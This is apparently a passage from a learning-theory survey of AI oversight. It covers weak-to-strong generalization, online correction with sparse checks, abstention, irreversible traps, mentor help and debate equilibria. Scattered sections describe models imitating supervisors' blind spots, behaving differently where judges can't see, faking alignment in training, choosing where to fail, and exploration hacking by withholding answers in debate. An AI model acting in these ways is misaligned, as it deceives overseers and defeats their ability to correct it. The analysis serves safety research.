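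The number of examples the student needs grows as s^(3/2), apart from logarithmic factors, and doesn't depend on d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, this is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants. For a moderately hard task, the corresponding bound for training the supervisor without knowledge of the smaller space is about a trillion. The student already knows this space from pretraining, so it needs the supervisor's labels only to find the right direction within it.

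The theorem guarantees only that the student's error in estimating θ shrinks to about the supervisor's own error, so it doesn't prove that the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor on the supervisor's task. The student's advantage is that it keeps what it knew about the other tasks, provided those tasks have enough units in the network and overlap little with the target task's space. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples from the full space makes the student forget tasks whose directions are similar to the target's. Awano and Suzuki tested these predictions only on artificial data.

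*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a student that learns a single direction w. The true labels depend on a direction v*, and the supervisor's labels depend on another direction that correlates with v*. The task is hard because it has no linear or quadratic trend to guide early training. A random starting direction in 10,000 dimensions has a correlation of only about 0.01 with v*. From such a start, the student makes almost no progress, even with true labels, when the number of examples is proportional to the dimension.

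Pretraining helps by starting the student closer to v*. Yao and colleagues model this with unlabelled data that vary more in one direction than in others, and they start w near that direction. Within a certain angle of v*, they prove that the average gradient g on the supervisor's labels satisfies

⟨g, w − v*⟩ ≥ μ‖w − v*‖² − φ‖w − v*‖,

where μ measures the pull towards the truth and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can change the gradient. The pull is stronger than the errors as long as w is further than φ/μ from v*. If μ = 1 and φ = 0.1, training moves the student towards the truth until it is about 6° away, after which progress may stop.

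The inequality can guarantee a student better than its supervisor only if the supervisor's direction lies outside the required angle of v*. A student that has copied the supervisor's direction matches all its labels, so its gradient is zero. If that direction were within the angle, the inequality would imply that φ/μ is at least the supervisor's own distance from the truth. The proof guarantees an angle of 0.6° to 6.1° for three common types of network unit, though in simulations the angle was about 50°.

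Yao and colleagues then tested students taken from hundreds of pretraining checkpoints of two language model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, but students from later checkpoints succeeded, and the change was fairly sudden. Success also correlated with how well a simple linear rule could extract high-level concepts from the model's internal activations. This is good evidence that pretraining matters for language models, but it doesn't show that the mechanism in the theorem is responsible, because later checkpoints are better in many ways.

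### Systematic errors

Human supervisors often make the same mistake repeatedly, like the judges in the earlier example who were impressed by length. Each theory has conditions under which a student would copy such a blind spot:

| Reason for discarding errors | When a systematic error survives |
|---|---|
| Neighbours outvote it | The inputs with wrong labels are mostly neighbours of one another |
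| The student can't express it | The student's principal representation includes the feature that causes the error |
| Noise averages out | Supervisors trained on different data would all make the same error |
| Training stops early | The student learns the error at least as fast as the truth |
| Pretraining starts the student near the truth | The error's effect on training is as strong as the pull of the truth |

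A preference for length could meet all of these conditions. Long, wrong answers may resemble one another more than they resemble short, correct ones, and length is easy for a network to represent and learn. In the early-stopping example, suppose the supervisor's other patterns had speed 1, like the truth. The student's error would then fall steadily to 0.1, the same as the supervisor's, and neither stopping early nor adding more labels from the same judges would lower it further.

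But students do not always copy systematic errors. The two-word rule for film reviews makes the same mistake every time it labels the same review, yet the SentenceBERT student corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews. Many of those reviews presumably had close paraphrases with correct labels. Copying depends on whether the student can separate the mistakes from similar inputs with correct labels, and a human blind spot that covers a whole subject may leave no such inputs.

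### Students that can model their supervisor

A more capable student can do worse if its extra ability helps it predict the supervisor's mistakes. In the example from Xue and colleagues, the student predicted 0.6y because it had no access to the noise ζ. If its principal representation also included ζ, training it to agree with the supervisor would teach it the supervisor's full prediction, 0.6y + 0.49ζ, and raise its error from 0.16 to 0.4.

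Predicting a supervisor exactly may take much more ability than the supervisor has. A LessWrong essay on weak-to-strong generalization compares this to emulating an old game console, which takes much more powerful hardware than the console had. A student that can't reproduce the process behind the supervisor's mistakes may treat them as random noise, as a reader does with typos in a textbook. On this view, a student moderately stronger than its supervisor could discard errors that a far stronger one would learn to imitate.

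This is a reason to be cautious about experiments in which one language model supervises another, because future models may find human errors easier to imitate, as Burns and colleagues warned. If a judge sees only part of what a system did, a student could also learn which part, and then match all her labels while behaving differently elsewhere. Dong and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues on a related failure, in which strong models appear to agree with their weak supervisors but fail in new situations or when goals conflict.

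## From low average error to avoiding single catastrophic errors

Most guarantees for learned systems limit only the average error. A system with an error rate of one in 10,000 will make about 1,000 errors in ten million decisions. If a single error could cause a disaster, a developer may want a 99% chance of no errors in those ten million decisions, which requires an error rate of about one in a billion. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is that low takes about 3 billion random tests, even if the system passes every one.

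The average also depends on where the inputs come from. If the inputs that cause errors become 100 times as common after deployment, the error rate rises from 0.01% to 1%. An adversary who finds one such input can submit it repeatedly. Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, but AISI describes a worse case, in which a capable model might choose where to fail.

### What online training bounds

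In online training, the system keeps learning from corrections while it is in use. In the theory, the inputs need not come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may even choose each one after seeing the system's earlier decisions. If total regret over T decisions is at most R(T), average regret is at most R(T)/T, which shrinks to zero as long as R(T) grows more slowly than T.

Suppose every decision is yes or no, and the overseer's rule is one of 1,024 candidates. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most 10 mistakes, because each correction rules out at least half of them. For infinite classes of rules, the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee is called the Littlestone dimension, d.

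No overseer can check ten million decisions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows that if she checks an average of k of the T decisions, chosen at random, the expected number of mistakes is at most (T/k) · d, where d is the most mistakes the learner can make on decisions she checks. If d = 10 and she checks 1% of the ten million decisions, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1,000, or one in 10,000 decisions, because the learner makes an average of 100 mistakes for each of the at most 10 that she checks.

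This bound doesn't limit how much harm any one mistake can do. All 1,000 could come in the first week, and any of them could be fatal. Checking every decision would reduce the number to 10, but each correction would still come after the damage. If the overseer's rule isn't among the candidates, typical regret bounds grow roughly as the square root of the number of decisions. For ten million decisions, this allows about 3,200 errors, ignoring constants, on top of those the best candidate would make.

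### Holding an error rate after deployment

AISI asked whether a system can keep its error rate at ε once it is in use. A system that has stopped learning can keep its error rate below Cε if no input becomes more than C times as common as it was in training, but developers rarely know C. Online training doesn't need this condition, but it guarantees only a low average error.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The argument relies on online training to keep the error rate steady, so it covers only low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad actions to cause unacceptable harm. In high-stakes settings, developers can't wait for an error and then correct it. A model that only pretended to share its developers' aims during training could also change its behaviour afterwards.

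One proposal in the sketch is to hold the error rate at ε for candidate actions and generate many candidates before taking any. AISI similarly suggests averaging over many outputs. Suppose a system with an error rate of one in 10,000 answers each yes-or-no question three times and follows the majority. If its errors are independent, the error rate falls to about 3 in 100 million, or an average of 0.3 errors in ten million decisions. But if it gets the same one question in 10,000 wrong every time, the majority vote doesn't help, and ten million decisions still produce 1,000 errors. A model that chose where to fail would make repeated errors like these.

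### Declining to act

AISI also asked whether a system can decline risky questions while regret stays bounded. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a simple version in which the system can either abstain, which always earns 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Familiar inputs lie near a central point where the policy works well. The policy's reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, so the possible loss grows as inputs become less familiar.

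The learner needs some caution, because one that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance from the central point is infinite. But caution also fails if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose L = 1 and all 1,000 inputs lie at distance 1,000. In one world, acting always gives a reward of 1, and in the other it always gives −999. Acting even once leads to a regret of at least 999 in the second world, while never acting leads to a regret of 1,000 in the first. If a coin toss decides which world is real, every learner has an expected regret of at least 499.5, so average regret can't shrink to zero.

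For independent inputs from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give a method whose average regret does shrink to zero. It abstains on inputs further than log T from the central point. Closer in, it divides the space into small cells and acts until the results show that acting in a cell is harmful. With n features, its regret is at most of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (log T)^(n+1) + T · (share of inputs beyond log T).

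This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of decisions. Always abstaining has a regret of at most T. Even with one feature, and ignoring constants, the bound's first term alone is larger than T until T reaches about 25 million.

The method answers only part of AISI's question, because AISI also wants the overseer to learn as much as possible. When the system abstains, it doesn't observe what would have happened, so it learns nothing about the inputs it declines.

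### Irreversible traps

Some tasks have no safe way to abstain. In an example that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to a state that earns 1 in every later round, and the other to a state that earns 0. Both states are permanent, and the learner has no information about which action is which. Its first choice is a guess, so over a million rounds its expected regret is about 500,000 in at least one of the two versions of the problem. A learner can't be safe if it can find out whether an action is fatal only by trying it.

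Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that someone resets the system from time to time, or that the system can always return to any state. Another way to avoid it is to compare the learner with a good policy only from the states the learner has reached. By that measure, a self-driving car that has crashed has no further regret, because no action could improve its position.

AISI wanted regret to grow more slowly than T in environments with traps, even when the truth lies outside the learner's class. In "Heaven or Hell", a learner can't guarantee this without help or prior knowledge of which action is safe. This holds even when the truth lies inside the class, provided the class contains both versions of "Heaven or Hell".

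### Asking for help

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the learner a mentor who shows, on request, what they would do in the current situation. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows, while the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help also approaches zero.

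The learner never sees the payoffs, since it can't tell from the absence of an accident how likely one was. It relies on an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, copying the mentor's action from one input to another changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

Local generalization and asking for help are not enough by themselves to avoid catastrophe. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and learning which one it is gives no information about the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action can carry an average risk of one in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds finds out the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000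 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%. In general, if the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum.

Learning becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension d. Finite VC dimension d is enough if the inputs are smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under uniform sampling. With two actions and n features, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove bounds of order

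regret: (dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) · ((d/σ) log T + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. (In the Littlestone case, σ drops out.) For a million rounds and one feature, the powers of T are 0.01 for regret and 100,000 for questions.

The algorithm learns a policy from questions asked at random, which limits how often it disagrees with the mentor. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor chose the same action for an earlier input within distance r of the current one, and if not, it asks the mentor. Each remaining mistake therefore adds a risk of at most L · r.

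In the example with ten million decisions and 1,000 mistakes, let L = 1 and r = 0.00001. The total added risk is at most 1,000 × 0.00001, or 1%. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the learner asks at most about 200,000 questions about unfamiliar inputs. Adding the 100,000 random checks brings the total to about 3% of decisions. But with two features, the limit on questions about unfamiliar inputs rises to around 20 billion, so the learner might have to ask every time. The method also needs a perfect measure of unfamiliarity, which no one yet knows how to build.

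Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a learner could also earn high rewards in a world with traps. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can, for tasks with infinitely many states and no resets. Regret here is the mentor's total reward minus the learner's when both start from the same state. Both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from logarithmic factors. The main step of the proof shows that a learner whose total added risk is small visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. If that risk is at most ρ, regret is at most (T + 1) · ρ, so average regret goes to zero as ρ does.

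This partly answers AISI's question about a truth outside the learner's class. The learner has no list of possible environments, so the environment only has to satisfy local generalization, but the mentor's policy must still be in the class. If the closest policy in the class disagreed with the mentor on 1% of ten million decisions, the learner could make 100,000 mistakes. With r = 0.00001, the bound on the added risk would then be 100%, which guarantees nothing.

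Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a far broader class that contains every computable environment. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is possible, so once it is used to high rewards, it sees little to gain from trying something new and a risk of losing much more. It hands control to a mentor when its predicted value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of earning −999 forever is enough to trigger the handover even if the agent otherwise expects the maximum reward of 1, since 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1.

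The agent also hands over to its mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn from them. Its performance approaches or exceeds the best mentor's at almost all times. For any catastrophe that a short program can recognise, a large enough L guarantees that the agent never causes it before a mentor does. But each extra bit in that program doubles the L required, and the bound on how often the agent hands over for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent may also avoid harmless new actions, and no computer can run it exactly.

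### How reliable the helper must be

All these guarantees compare the learner with its mentor. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, the chance of getting through ten million rounds safely is about 0.005%, and a learner with zero regret does no better. Raising that chance to 99% would require a risk of one in a billion per round, which is as hard to verify for a mentor as for an AI system. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

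Consistent errors in feedback also add up. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) studies a learner that infers rewards from verbal feedback. If the inferred rewards can be wrong by up to δ, the regret bound over T rounds rises by 2δT. With δ = 0.0001 and ten million rounds, that adds 2,000 to the bound. Occasional misjudgements do less harm if they cancel out on average, but they may not cancel out when the judge sees only part of what a system did.

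An adversarial expert can leave a learner worse off than no expert would. In simulations for *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025), an expert who chose at random among the wrong actions gave the learner no benefit in the worst case. An adversarial expert could convince the learner that it was in a different world, which raised its regret above that of a learner with no information.

Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor inherits the consequences of earlier actions by other policies. Even a good mentor may therefore be unable to rescue the situation. For example, a careful driver who has never had an accident may still crash if the car hands over control halfway round a bend at high speed.

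### Guarantees that depend on training reaching an equilibrium

Debate is meant to let a person judge questions she couldn't answer alone. In earlier versions, a dishonest debater could break an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side could find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to prevent this. A prover breaks its answer into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then picks one probability to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until a person can judge it. If nobody can check the claims, the estimator can give them low probabilities, and the prover can't reliably show which probability is wrong.

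An honest prover can win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't alter the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with similar computing effort, even if the argument is unstable. (A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability.)

The protocol succeeds if the prover answers almost all questions from a given distribution correctly in every equilibrium of the game. In an equilibrium, the prover has chosen its best strategy, given that the estimator will respond as well as it can. This is another average guarantee, so it allows rare errors and doesn't cover a change in that distribution. Even correct answers may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can still reveal information in the transcript that they shouldn't.

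The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. In a much simpler game, one player chooses x and earns xy, while the other chooses y and earns −xy. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by changing alone. But if they start anywhere else and both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, their distance from this equilibrium grows by 64% in 100 steps. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. Remedies exist for games this simple, but AISI notes that learning theory's convergence guarantees generally require convexity, which neural network training lacks.

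A capable model might also deliberately prevent convergence. In exploration hacking, a debater withholds its best answers so that training cannot reinforce them. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, AISI asks for a protocol that provably prevents this, and asks whether some learning rate would guarantee convergence to an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy. Without such a result, a developer needs separate evidence that training has come close enough to an equilibrium for the theorem to apply.
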